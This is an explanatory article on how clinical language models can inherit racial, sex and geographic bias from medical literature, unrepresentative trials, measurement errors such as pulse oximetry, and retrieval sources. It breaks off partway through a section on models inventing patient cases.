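# Bias that clinical language models inherit from medical literature and training data

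## How a language model learns medicine, and where unequal care can enter

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, one small piece at a time. Services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. In medicine, people use these models to sort patients by urgency (triage), suggest diagnoses and treatments, write up consultations, and answer the public's health questions. A "clinical language model" is any model that does one of these jobs, even if it wasn't built for medicine.

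Clinical language models learn medicine from what people have written about it. Much of that writing is sound, but it contains little about some populations, and part of it records care that was worse for some groups than for others. A model could pass the same unequal care on to new patients. Studies of whether this happens get different results depending on the model, the task and the test method.

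### Who uses these systems

Doctors adopted AI tools quickly. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of responding US physicians had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. Thirty per cent used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 17% for help with diagnosis. In November, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* that more than half of physicians now use AI daily, based on a survey by Doximity, a company that offers doctors its own AI tools.

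Usage data are a useful check on surveys, which depend on what doctors remember and choose to report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and over that time US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries. Of these, 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least able to notice that a recommendation suits one kind of patient and not another. Yet Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*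 that evaluators still rely largely on hypothetical or exam-style questions instead of the ones doctors ask at work.

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note has also spread. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of 2,784 US hospitals using the record system of Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted such a tool by June 2025. Adoption was more likely in hospitals with stronger finances and in those in metropolitan areas.

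Patients also use chatbots themselves. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose, including 25% who wanted to work out what was causing their symptoms and 15% who wanted help deciding whether to see a doctor, which amounts to triage at home. Some 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Poorer users, though, more often turn to a chatbot because they lack an alternative. In a poll from early 2026 by KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, 32% of AI health users with household incomes under $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Only about six in ten of those who asked AI about their physical health followed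 up with a doctor or other provider.

### Where the medical content comes from

Pretraining supplies most of what a model knows. Developers gather a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, which includes web pages, books, journal articles and discussion forums. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. The training procedure compares that prediction with the token that really followed and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make a better prediction next time. For a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, training pushes down the sum

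−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Nothing in that sum refers to truth or fairness. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that in texts about a broken leg a strong painkiller follows in 70 of 100 cases when the patient is White and in 50 of 100 when the patient is Black, and that nothing else in the text separates the cases. The best possible predictor then gives the painkiller a probability of 0.7 for one patient and 0.5 for the other. It has learned the text correctly, and the text describes unequal treatment.

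Hospital records are mostly private, so models learn about medical practice mostly secondhand, from case reports, textbooks, guidelines and people's accounts of their own illnesses. The corpus also leaves out much of what doctors and patients know but don't write down. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) argues that models may therefore lack the context that real medical conversation depends on.

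Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as exam questions with worked answers or clinicians' replies to patients. Hospitals can do it themselves with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on local machines. A model fine-tuned on a hospital's notes learns from that hospital's mix of patients and picks up its habits, good and bad.

In alignment training, people, or another model standing in for them, compare possible answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This passes on the raters' idea of a good answer, including their idea of normal care. Developers also use this stage to make models careful about race, sex and similar attributes. Young and Matthews (2026) explain in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* that an explicit label such as "Black woman" may trigger a guarded response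 that an indirect cue, such as a name, would not. A model could therefore behave well on a test that states the patient's race and less well on an ordinary note that only hints at it.

Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. The system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model to answer from. OpenEvidence works this way, and eMarketer reports that it has content agreements with *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, two of the most prominent medical journals. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) asked it 150 standardised questions and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no invented references, and most of the cited papers were recent and high-impact. They did not test whether the papers supported the answers. Retrieval should keep many unfounded medical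 claims from the web out of the answers, but it can't fill gaps in the literature. If the trials behind a guideline enrolled few patients from some group, a faithful summary of that guideline will have the same gap.

The last source is the patient's record, when a clinician, a hospital system or the patient puts it into the prompt (the text that the model receives with the question). KFF found that 13% of all US adults had given an AI tool personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. A record contains measurements, but also other people's judgements, such as how bad the pain seemed, whether the patient was "difficult", and which tests somebody thought worth ordering. It also contains local shorthand. Artsi and colleagues give the example of "OD", which means once daily in Britain and the right eye in North America.

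Language models will increasingly read patient records that a model helped draft. Artsi and colleagues describe a test on 100 emergency visits in which discharge summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, left out clinically relevant information in 47% of cases. Newer models should do better, but omissions matter at any error rate because a model that later reads the note won't find the missing information there.

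The stage at which a problem enters affects what anyone can do about it. Within days, a hospital can change the documents its system retrieves or the notes it feeds in, but it cannot change the pretraining corpus of a commercial model and usually does not know what that corpus contained.

### Disparity, inequity and bias

Writers on this subject often use "disparity", "inequity" and "bias" interchangeably, which makes it hard to tell what a study has found. A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in care or health outcomes. An *inequity* is a disparity that is avoidable and unfair. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, which is a disparity but mostly not an inequity. If women in one district die of it more often because the nearest clinic has no scanner, that is both. *Bias* in a model is a systematic difference in its outputs between groups that the patients' clinical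 needs do not justify.

Suppose an emergency department gives Black patients with broken legs pain relief less often than White patients with the same injury. The hospital then installs a model that recommends the same drug and dose for the same fracture, whoever the patient is. The model is unbiased, but the disparity may persist because staff reach some patients later than others or set the advice aside. In another department, doctors treat everyone alike, but the model suggests a weaker drug whenever the note identifies the patient as Black. That model is biased, but there is no disparity in care as long as the doctors notice and overrule it every time.

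A record that understates a patient's needs falls between these cases. Suppose a triage nurse writes down "4 out of 10" for a Black patient whose pain is really an 8, and the model responds sensibly to a 4. Changing the patient's race in the note doesn't change the recommendation, so the model would pass a test that varies only how the patient is described. But if nurses do this regularly, Black patients as a group get weaker recommendations than they need. That is bias by the definition above, which compares outputs with patients' needs, even though it entered through the prompt and not through the model's parameters.

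### The human record on pain

Pain treatment is the clearest example of unequal care that a model might learn from medical records. No blood test or scan measures pain, so treatment depends on how a clinician interprets the patient's report and behaviour. In the United States, those interpretations have differed by race for as long as researchers have checked. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) summarises evidence that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients' in every setting and for every type of pain, probably because they underestimate it and also because they treat it less when they do recognise it. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism*, a review of pain disparities, cites a study of emergency care for broken arms and legs, where the injury itself is not in doubt. Black patients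 in that study were significantly less likely than White patients to get painkillers, despite reporting similar pain.

Young and Matthews recount that opioid prescribing in emergency departments rose after the quality campaigns of the late 1990s, but White patients remained more likely than others to receive an opioid.

Unequal pain treatment can also mean relying too heavily on opioids. *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany*, an article on pain and racism, reports US research from 2024 on pain relief after surgery. Black patients were less likely to get a combination of different pain medicines, which controls pain better, and 74% more likely to get opioids alone. A model that learned both patterns might recommend too little opioid medication for a Black patient in the emergency room and rely too heavily on opioids after an operation. These two errors could cancel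 out in an audit that counted only opioid prescriptions.

The evidence on sex is less consistent than the evidence on race. In one emergency-department cohort that Young and Matthews describe, men and women had similar pain scores, but 60% of women and 67% of men received some pain relief, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Other studies have found mixed results.

Clinicians treat the same pain differently partly because of an old belief that Black people feel less of it. *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* traces the belief to James Marion Sims, a nineteenth-century surgeon who operated on enslaved Black women without anaesthesia, and suggests that teaching materials may help sustain it. Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, found in a series of experiments that both White and Black Americans,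 including registered nurses, assumed Black people feel less pain than White people. Their later experiments traced the assumption more to perceived social status and the hardship associated with it than to race itself. If training text contains the same association, a model might respond to signs of poverty in a note that never mentions race.

Four years later, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) published the study that most papers on language models cite. They first surveyed White laypeople and found that those who strongly endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people gave lower pain ratings to Black subjects. They then studied 222 White medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training), half of whom endorsed such beliefs. For example, 40% of first- and second-year students believed that Black people's skin is thicker than White people's, according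 to *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024). *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*, a review of chronic pain care, reports that trainees who held the false beliefs rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients' and made worse treatment recommendations for Black patients. Trainees who did not hold them rated Black patients' pain higher, if anything, and showed no bias in their treatment choices.

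This is good evidence that false beliefs and poor treatment choices occur together in the same people. It is weaker evidence of how much of the national gap such beliefs explain, because the participants were trainees judging hypothetical patients. A consensus review that Young and Matthews cite also attributes the gap to a combination of causes involving patients, clinicians and the health system.

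Developers can train a language model to reject the claim about thicker skin, but the model could still keep the habit of giving less pain relief, because that habit is a pattern spread across many texts, none of which needs to contain a false statement. GPT-2 and GPT-3, early models that predate alignment training, recommended pain treatment differently by race and gender, which Young and Matthews take as proof that models can learn the disparity from text. Their own audit of much newer models found no difference by race or sex that remained after statistical correction.

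The human record is therefore not enough to predict what a model will do. Researchers still have to establish which of the record's gaps and habits carry over into the model's recommendations, and at which stage they enter. To do that, they need a way to detect them in models that sometimes change their answers when nothing about the patient has changed. They also have to find out whether patients are harmed, since a biased answer does not necessarily lead to an injury.

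## Who is missing from the medical evidence

A group is underrepresented when its share of the evidence is smaller than its share of the people who need care. Researchers often express this as a participation-to-prevalence ratio. If women are 50% of the people with a disease but 30% of the participants in its trials, their ratio is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. *Sex-related differences in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* explains the convention that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 counts as similar representation.

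A low ratio shows that a group is absent, or nearly so, but research can have two other faults even when the ratio is good. Researchers may enrol plenty of people from a group but measure them with an instrument that works badly on them. Or they may study the group mainly in connection with a few diseases, so that doctors know a fair amount about mental illness in the group, for example, but very little about cancer.

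### Race, sex and age in clinical trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the demographic make-up of participants in pivotal trials, the late-stage trials on which it bases its approval of a drug. *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs* (Zaaijer and Groen, 2025) compared 341 of these trials with the census. A trial passed for a group unless the group's share of participants was significantly below its share of the US population. Only 6% of trials passed for all four of the largest groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). For drugs approved in 2023, 23% of trials passed for Black participants and 81% for Asian participants. The comparison leaves out American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders because too few of them enrol for a meaningful statistical comparison.

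Much of the shortage of Black participants seems to come from where companies hold their trials. In trials held entirely in the US, Black people made up 17.7% of participants on average, more than their 13.7% share of the US population. But most pivotal trials recruit internationally, and the median share of US participants fell from 47% for drugs approved in 2020 to 25% for those approved in 2023. Companies favour countries whose regulators have signed up to common rules on trial data, and run less than 3% of trials elsewhere.

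Coverage also varies by disease. Black participants made up 38% of the average psychiatric trial and 4% of the average cancer trial. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* compares each group's share of cancer trial enrolment with its share of cancer cases, and reports ratios of 0.26 for Black patients, 0.50 for Hispanic patients, 0.97 for White patients and 1.50 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Many of the Asian and Pacific Islander participants probably enrolled in Asia, and "Asian" combines people of East Asian and South Asian descent, so the 1.50 ratio is little help in judging how well the evidence fits an Indian American patient.

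Sometimes a group is almost entirely absent from clinical trials. *Racial and Ethnic Diversity in Clinical Trials for Disease Modifying Drugs*, a review of 37 Parkinson's disease trials, reports 22 Black participants among 11,022. Only 19 of the trials reported race, so the true number could be higher.

Women are still underrepresented in trials on average, although the common claim that trials exclude them is out of date. Kaplan, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sex Distribution of Clinical Trial Participants*, found that 95.3% of 24,659 phase 3 trials of conditions that affect both sexes included both, but they could not tell how many women each trial enrolled. Serra‐Burriel, Schlossmacher and Vokinger (2026), in *Quantification of Age and Sex Ratio Differences between Trial and Target Population*, found that women's share of participants was on average 4.3 percentage points below their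 share of patients, or 8.2 points when larger trials were given more weight. The shortfall varies by disease. Zaaijer and Groen (2026), in *Sex representation in trials relative to indication-specific disease burden in FDA-approved drugs*, found that women's enrolment matched or exceeded their share of patients in 67% of 191 trial cohorts, but fell short in 8 of 11 cardiovascular cohorts and 13 of 19 cohorts for autoimmune and inflammatory diseases. The autoimmune and inflammatory result was largely because of plaque psoriasis, where women are about 54% of patients but were 30% of participants.

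Old gaps in the evidence matter more for a language model than for a doctor who keeps up to date, because the model's pretraining corpus includes decades of earlier writing. Kaplan and colleagues point out that many drugs still in common use won approval based on trials that enrolled mostly men. Women clear the sleeping pill zolpidem more slowly than men, for example, but the FDA lowered the recommended dose for them only about two decades after approving the drug. Models can still learn from what people wrote about zolpidem in the meantime.

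Serra‐Burriel and colleagues found that trial participants are also younger than patients, by 4.8 years on average and by 9.9 years for diseases whose average patient is 70 or older. They suggest that entry rules are partly responsible, since trials often exclude people who have several illnesses or take several medicines, as many older patients do.

### Where research happens and who publishes it

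High-income countries host more than half of the world's clinical trials and low-income countries less than 1%, according to *Enhancing global clinical trial transparency for better health outcomes for all*. *Overcoming Vaccine Inequities and Research Gaps in Africa* puts Africa's share before the pandemic at 2%, although the continent bears more than 20% of the global disease burden. The ratio of Africa's trial share to its disease burden is therefore below 0.1, lower than for any of the groups in the US cancer trials. Of the 5,645 childhood cancer trials in *The Global Clinical Trial Landscape for Children and Adolescents With Cancer*, 81.2% are in high-income countries.

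Health research funding and researchers are both concentrated in high-income countries. The World Health Organization's *Global Observatory on Health R&D* reports that major international funders award 0.2% of their research grants to low-income countries, and that high-income countries have 59 times as many health researchers as low-income countries.

*Exploring the potential impact of medical errors research on population health* sorts 2,639 articles on medical errors by the income of the country they came from. High-income countries produced 83% of them, while low-income countries produced only eleven articles in three decades. This is only one field, but medical errors happen in every health system. Papers from the poorer countries were more often free to read, which should make it easier for developers to include them in a corpus, but low-income countries published too few for this to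 help much.

### Genetic studies and skin images

Genome-wide association studies (GWAS) scan the DNA of many people for variants that tend to occur with a disease. As of mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all participants, according to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, and studies on Europeans dominate almost as much as they did when researchers first counted in 2009. *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* puts the European share at almost 100% for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A growing number of studies don't report ancestry, which makes the gap harder to track. *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* treats this as a kind of progress, because it reflects a better understanding that race and genetic ancestry are different things.

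Pictures of skin are similarly unbalanced. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, dark skin appears in 4.84% of the journal images and light skin in 65.58%. This matters for language models even when they are given only text, because authors who mostly see light skin will describe a rash or an infected wound as "red", and redness is harder to see on dark skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that only 2.1% of images in the datasets used to train skin cancer software had a skin-type label, so in most cases nobody can check who is missing. Software trained mainly on fair skin did much worse on darker skin. But a program trained mainly on East Asian patients did badly on White Americans, which suggests that the errors come from gaps in the training images and not only from dark skin being harder to read.

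### Bad measurement: the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* shows, in experiments on pigs, that skin pigment makes the red-light signal respond less to changes in oxygen. As a result, the reading on dark skin falls too little when oxygen falls.

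*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in 903 intensive care patients in England. The researchers tested five models of fingertip oximeter that the National Health Service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. They checked each reading against a blood sample and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of inferring it from ethnicity. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin.

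Small errors in oximeter readings matter because patients and doctors act on thresholds. The home-monitoring guidance told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the blood sample showed a saturation of 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on lighter skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6% to 62.2% on darker skin. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* explains that readings from Black patients are slightly too high on average and also more scattered, which together roughly double the risk that a dangerously low level goes unnoticed. Martin and colleagues' patients were far sicker than most people who use these devices at home, so the exact rates may not apply to home users, but the direction of the bias is well established. An earlier study, which the teaching paper *The Silent Saboteur*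 cites, found hidden low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%.

A study could enrol a representative share of Black patients and still get their results wrong if it measured their oxygen with pulse oximeters, which overestimate oxygen levels on dark skin. Patient records can contain the same error. If a note lists "oxygen saturation 95%" when the true figure is 91%, a model cannot detect the difference. The model may well have learned about this bias from the literature, but notes rarely mention skin tone, and race is a poor substitute for it.

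### What a trial can tell doctors about a small group

Suppose a trial enrols 10,000 people and assigns half of them to a new drug. Over the next year, 10% of the untreated patients have a heart attack, compared with 8% of those on the drug. The numbers are invented. With n people in each arm and event rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% interval around the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

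Suppose a trial has 5,000 people in each arm, and 10% of the control arm and 8% of the treated arm have heart attacks. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.1 points, so the trial shows that the drug works. A group that makes up 5% of each arm has only 250 people per arm. If its heart attack rates are the same, it has 25 heart attacks in the control arm and 20 in the treated arm, and the interval widens to plus or minus 5 points. The results for this group are consistent with a drug that prevents seven heart attacks per hundred people and with one that causes three.

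| Group's share of the trial | People per arm | Difference, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,000 | 2 ± 1.1 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 13.7% | 685 | 2 ± 3.0 | −1.0 to 5.0 |
| 5% | 250 | 2 ± 5.0 | −3.0 to 7.0 |
| 1% | 50 | 2 ± 11.2 | −9.2 to 13.2 |

The published paper can therefore give the average effect but not the effect in the small group. Guidelines, textbooks and exam answers then repeat that the drug lowers the rate from 10% to 8%, and few add that nobody knows how well this holds for a particular group. A model trained to predict such text will most likely give the same figures just as confidently for a patient from the small group.

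Extending the majority's result to other patients is often right, because many drugs work in much the same way in most people. Without better evidence, the average is usually the best guess. But the model's answers aren't labeled as guesses, so a doctor can't tell whether one is based on 5,000 similar patients or 50. Occasionally the guess will be wrong. Zaaijer and Groen's 2025 study describes a gene variant that affects how the body processes at least 22 drugs. About 76.5% of people with African ancestry carry it, compared with 2.78% of people with European ancestry, so a trial of mostly White patients could easily miss its effects.

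### Is population share the right target?

Studies of representation often use the census as the standard, but a trial can match the census and still include too few people from a group to show whether a drug works in them. Black Americans are 13.7% of the US population, and in the table's example, a trial that enrolled exactly that share would still leave an interval for the drug's effect in Black patients that includes zero. Census parity would be close to useless for a group that makes up 1% of the population. Precision depends on how many people from the group take part, not on their share of the trial, and the example trial would need about 1,570 of them per arm, or 31% of its participants, to show that the drug works in that group. Researchers who want an answer about a small group have to recruit more of its members than parity requires, or pool several trials. Martin and colleagues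 took the first approach and deliberately recruited extra patients with darker skin.

The census is also the wrong comparison for any disease that is much more common in some groups than in others. Most Americans with sickle cell disease are Black, so a trial of a sickle cell drug in which 13.7% of participants were Black would severely underrepresent them. In trials for systemic sclerosis, a rare disease that hardens the skin and organs, 4.9% of participants were Black, compared with 12.4% of people in the census, according to *Racial and ethnic representation in systemic sclerosis clinical trials*. Black Americans tend to get this disease more often and more severely than White Americans, so the real shortfall is probably larger than this gap. Similarly, people over 85 made up 3.2% of recruits in the latest year covered by *Inclusion of older adults in UK clinical research*, close to their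 share of the population but surely far below their share of people who are sick.

Comparing enrolment with the number of patients is better, and the definition at the start of this section requires it. But that number depends on who gets a diagnosis. If doctors tend to miss a disease in women, official figures will understate how many women have it, and a trial can match those figures while enrolling too few women. Zaaijer and Groen make this point about their own benchmark in the 2026 study.

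There can also be scientific reasons to recruit minority groups well above their share of the population. Researchers discovered that about 2% of African Americans, but fewer than 0.1% of European Americans, carry mutations in the PCSK9 gene that lower cholesterol and protect the heart. A sample of 1,000 people that matched the census would contain about three Black carriers. The discovery led to a new class of cholesterol drugs, which doctors now prescribe to patients of every background.

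Comparing a trial's demographics with the census is a useful way to spot poor representation, since anyone can do it and a cancer trial with 4% Black participants falls short by any reasonable standard. But a trial can match the census and still not provide good enough evidence.

### Does retrieval fill the gaps?

A tool that looks up journal articles before answering should depend less on what its model learned in pretraining, but there is little research on whether such tools serve everyone equally well. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that searched up to January 2026, found only eleven studies of OpenEvidence of any kind.

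*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Eleven clinicians in six countries gave OpenEvidence ten common cases, beginning each query with their hospital and country. They rated 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references came from the US and none from the Global South, and the tool did not suggest malaria for a child with a fever in Kenya. Clinicians in the US usually found work by local experts among the references, while those elsewhere rarely did, as one would expect if the tool cited much the same American papers to everybody.

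This was a small study. Four of the eight clinicians outside the US worked in Taiwan, nobody repeated a query to see how much the answers varied by chance, and the product has changed since the searches were run in mid-2025. Still, the malaria case is informative because researchers have written extensively about the disease, with much of that work about African children. If the tool missed malaria, the problem was in which sources it selected or how it used them.

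Other evidence suggests selection is part of the problem. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, examined the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. For health questions in English, 48.2% of the sources were local in Australia, 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. They identified local sources by web address, so a Nigerian hospital with a ".com" address would count as foreign, and the true figures are probably somewhat higher. But when they asked the same questions in Korean instead of English, the local share in South Korea rose from 2.7% to 36.4%, which shows that local pages existed but the English questions didn't bring them up.

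Chatbots may share a bias toward American and British sources, so switching to another one may not help. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) collected 1,249 references from nine chatbots that answered questions about surgery. Most of the references came from the US or the UK, with no significant difference between the chatbots. The researchers work in British hospitals and asked in English, which may explain some of the British sources. They also link the pattern to where research takes place, since about 83% of clinical trial sites are in OECD countries, which are mostly rich.

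*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which language models chose references for scientific papers. The models showed slightly less bias by country and ethnicity than human authors do, but they strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious journals. That preference is mostly sensible for medical questions, and it is presumably one reason why Lotan and colleagues found so many high-impact papers among OpenEvidence's citations. But a small trial from Malawi is unlikely to appear in a top journal, even if it is the only trial that enrolled patients like the one being asked about. The problem is worse when citations come from only a few sources. For mental health questions in English, ten websites supplied 43.6% of the 10,959 citations in *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of several AI services.

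Retrieval can add its own bias. *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) describes tests that varied the patient's race and gender in medical questions. Performance differed between groups, partly because the system retrieved different documents and partly because of how the model used them. Majority voting over several answers was one of the methods that narrowed the gaps.

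Developers can fix a tool's poor selection of studies. OpenEvidence has begun working with 45 Rwandan clinicians to adapt its tool to places with fewer resources, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*. Better searching can't make up for trials that were never run, but a tool could look up who took part in the trials it cites. The FDA already publishes those figures for new drugs, and a doctor who saw that 4% of a trial's participants were Black would know to be more cautious about applying the answer to a Black patient.

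## From skewed text and records to skewed outputs

If a language model treats groups of patients differently, its training text is a likely source of the difference. But finding the same pattern in the text and in the model's outputs doesn't prove that the model learned it from the text, because both may reflect who gets the disease. Lupus mostly affects women, so accurate textbooks and an accurate model will both describe mostly women. To show convincingly that a model inherited a bias, researchers need evidence that the text misrepresents reality, that the outputs misrepresent it in the same way, and that changing the text changes the outputs.

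To study the link between skewed text and records and skewed outputs, researchers have counted words in training text, asked models to invent patients, altered the numbers inside models, and trained models on hospitals' past decisions.

### Counting words in training text

How often a fact appears in the training text affects whether a model learns it. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) tested models on abbreviations that doctors use in notes, and estimated how often each one appeared with its medical meaning in open corpora. In one of their two test sets, the correlation between frequency and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models. "AVSS" (no fever, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in one hospital's discharge notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma, a corpus of more than two trillion tokens. Every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet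 got this abbreviation wrong.

For disputed medical claims, the balance of opinion in the training text seems to matter more than the amount of text. Dolma contains roughly 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism, but about 330 that support magnet therapy for arthritis. Among documents that take a side, though, 31% support the vaccine claim and 66% support magnet therapy. None of the three models with open corpora rejected the magnet claim. Jia and colleagues tested only twelve claims, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

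Associations between diseases and groups of people are harder to count. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched for 18 diseases in RedPajama, an open corpus that imitates the training text of Meta's first Llama model. They looked for words that refer to race or gender in the 50 words before and the 50 words after each mention of a disease. Only 8.23% of disease mentions had a race term within that range. Of those race terms, 45.70% referred to Black people, who are 12.05% of the US population. White people accounted for 37.66% of the terms and 57.84% of the population, and Hispanic people for 7.89% of the terms and 18.73% of the population.

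Black race terms appear near only about 4% of disease mentions in the corpus, because most mentions have no race term nearby. Some of that 4% isn't about people, since the search also matched "black" used as a colour. The 45.70% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of the corpus's content about disease concerns Black patients.

Hansen and colleagues also point to the "white default", the habit of mentioning a patient's race only when the patient isn't White. This habit alone could produce a figure like theirs. Suppose 12 of 100 case reports describe Black patients and 58 describe White patients, and authors state the race of every Black patient but only 15 of the White ones. Then 12 of those 27 mentions of race, or 44%, refer to Black patients, even though the reports match the population. A model trained on such text may still write "Black" too often when it has to state a race.

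### Do models follow the counts?

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), by a team that overlaps with Hansen's, compared word counts with the behaviour of models trained on the same text. The team counted words for 89 diseases and six racial or ethnic groups in The Pile, another open corpus, then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of small models pretrained only on The Pile.

Chen and colleagues' counts look very different from Hansen's. White was the most frequent group for 87 of the 89 diseases. One likely reason is that The Pile contains many biomedical papers, where "white" often appears in "white blood cells". The researchers tried software that could distinguish this use from the racial one, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size.

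To test the models, they put each disease and each group into ten sentence patterns, such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and measured how probable each sentence was according to the model. This gave a ranking of the groups for each disease. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of groups to see whether two rankings put them in the same order:

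τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Five groups make ten pairs. If two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

For the 15 diseases with usable official statistics, the models' rankings had almost no relation to real prevalence, with tau close to zero at every model size. The rankings were usually closer to the counts in The Pile, especially for gender, as one would expect if the models had learned their associations from the text. But the match was poor. The top-ranked racial group often differed between the models and The Pile, and larger models followed the gender counts less closely than smaller ones. The models ranked Hispanic people second to last for almost every disease, whereas in The Pile Indigenous people held that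 place for 86 of the 89. The paper's introduction describes the models' associations as aligned with the corpus, which is more than these results support.

Part of the mismatch may come from the test itself. "Pacific Islander" is a rare phrase, so the models will assign a low probability to a sentence containing it, whatever the disease. Pacific Islanders did come last in the models' rankings.

Chen and colleagues also found that alignment training did not make the associations more accurate in models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 1.5. Among the large Llama 2 models, two common methods left the order of the racial groups almost unchanged (tau of at least 0.8 compared with the original model). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, and further pretraining on medical text both changed the order more. In English, all the aligned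 Llama 2 models shifted towards women and away from Black people, but none came closer to the real figures.

Llama 2 favoured Black people when the test sentences were in English or Spanish but White people when they were in Chinese or French, although the sentences were about America in every language. Chen and colleagues suspect that the mix of pretraining text matters more than alignment, but say they have no good explanation.

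The most direct way to test for inheritance is to change the training text and keep everything else the same. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained nine models from scratch, using three model designs and three corpora, each cut to 89 billion tokens. Two corpora came from the general web, and the third, HC4, consisted almost entirely of scientific papers, with clinical guidelines making up about 0.03%. They had each model continue the opening words of Wikipedia articles about people, and used software to rate the emotional tone of the results. Models trained on HC4 generally wrote more neutrally about ethnic groups, while those trained on FineWeb, one of the web corpora, tended to write more positively about all of them. Training text therefore shapes how a model writes about groups of people, but differences in tone may not carry over to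 treatment decisions, and the results also varied between model designs trained on the same text.

### Asking models to invent patients

In the best-known study of skewed outputs, Zack and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to write a short case about a patient with a particular disease, including the patient's demographic details. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) summarise the findings in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. GPT-4 made the patient a woman in 97% of rheumatoid arthritis cases, although only about 66% of real patients are women. It also exaggerated the links between Black patients and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and between Asian patients and hepatitis B.

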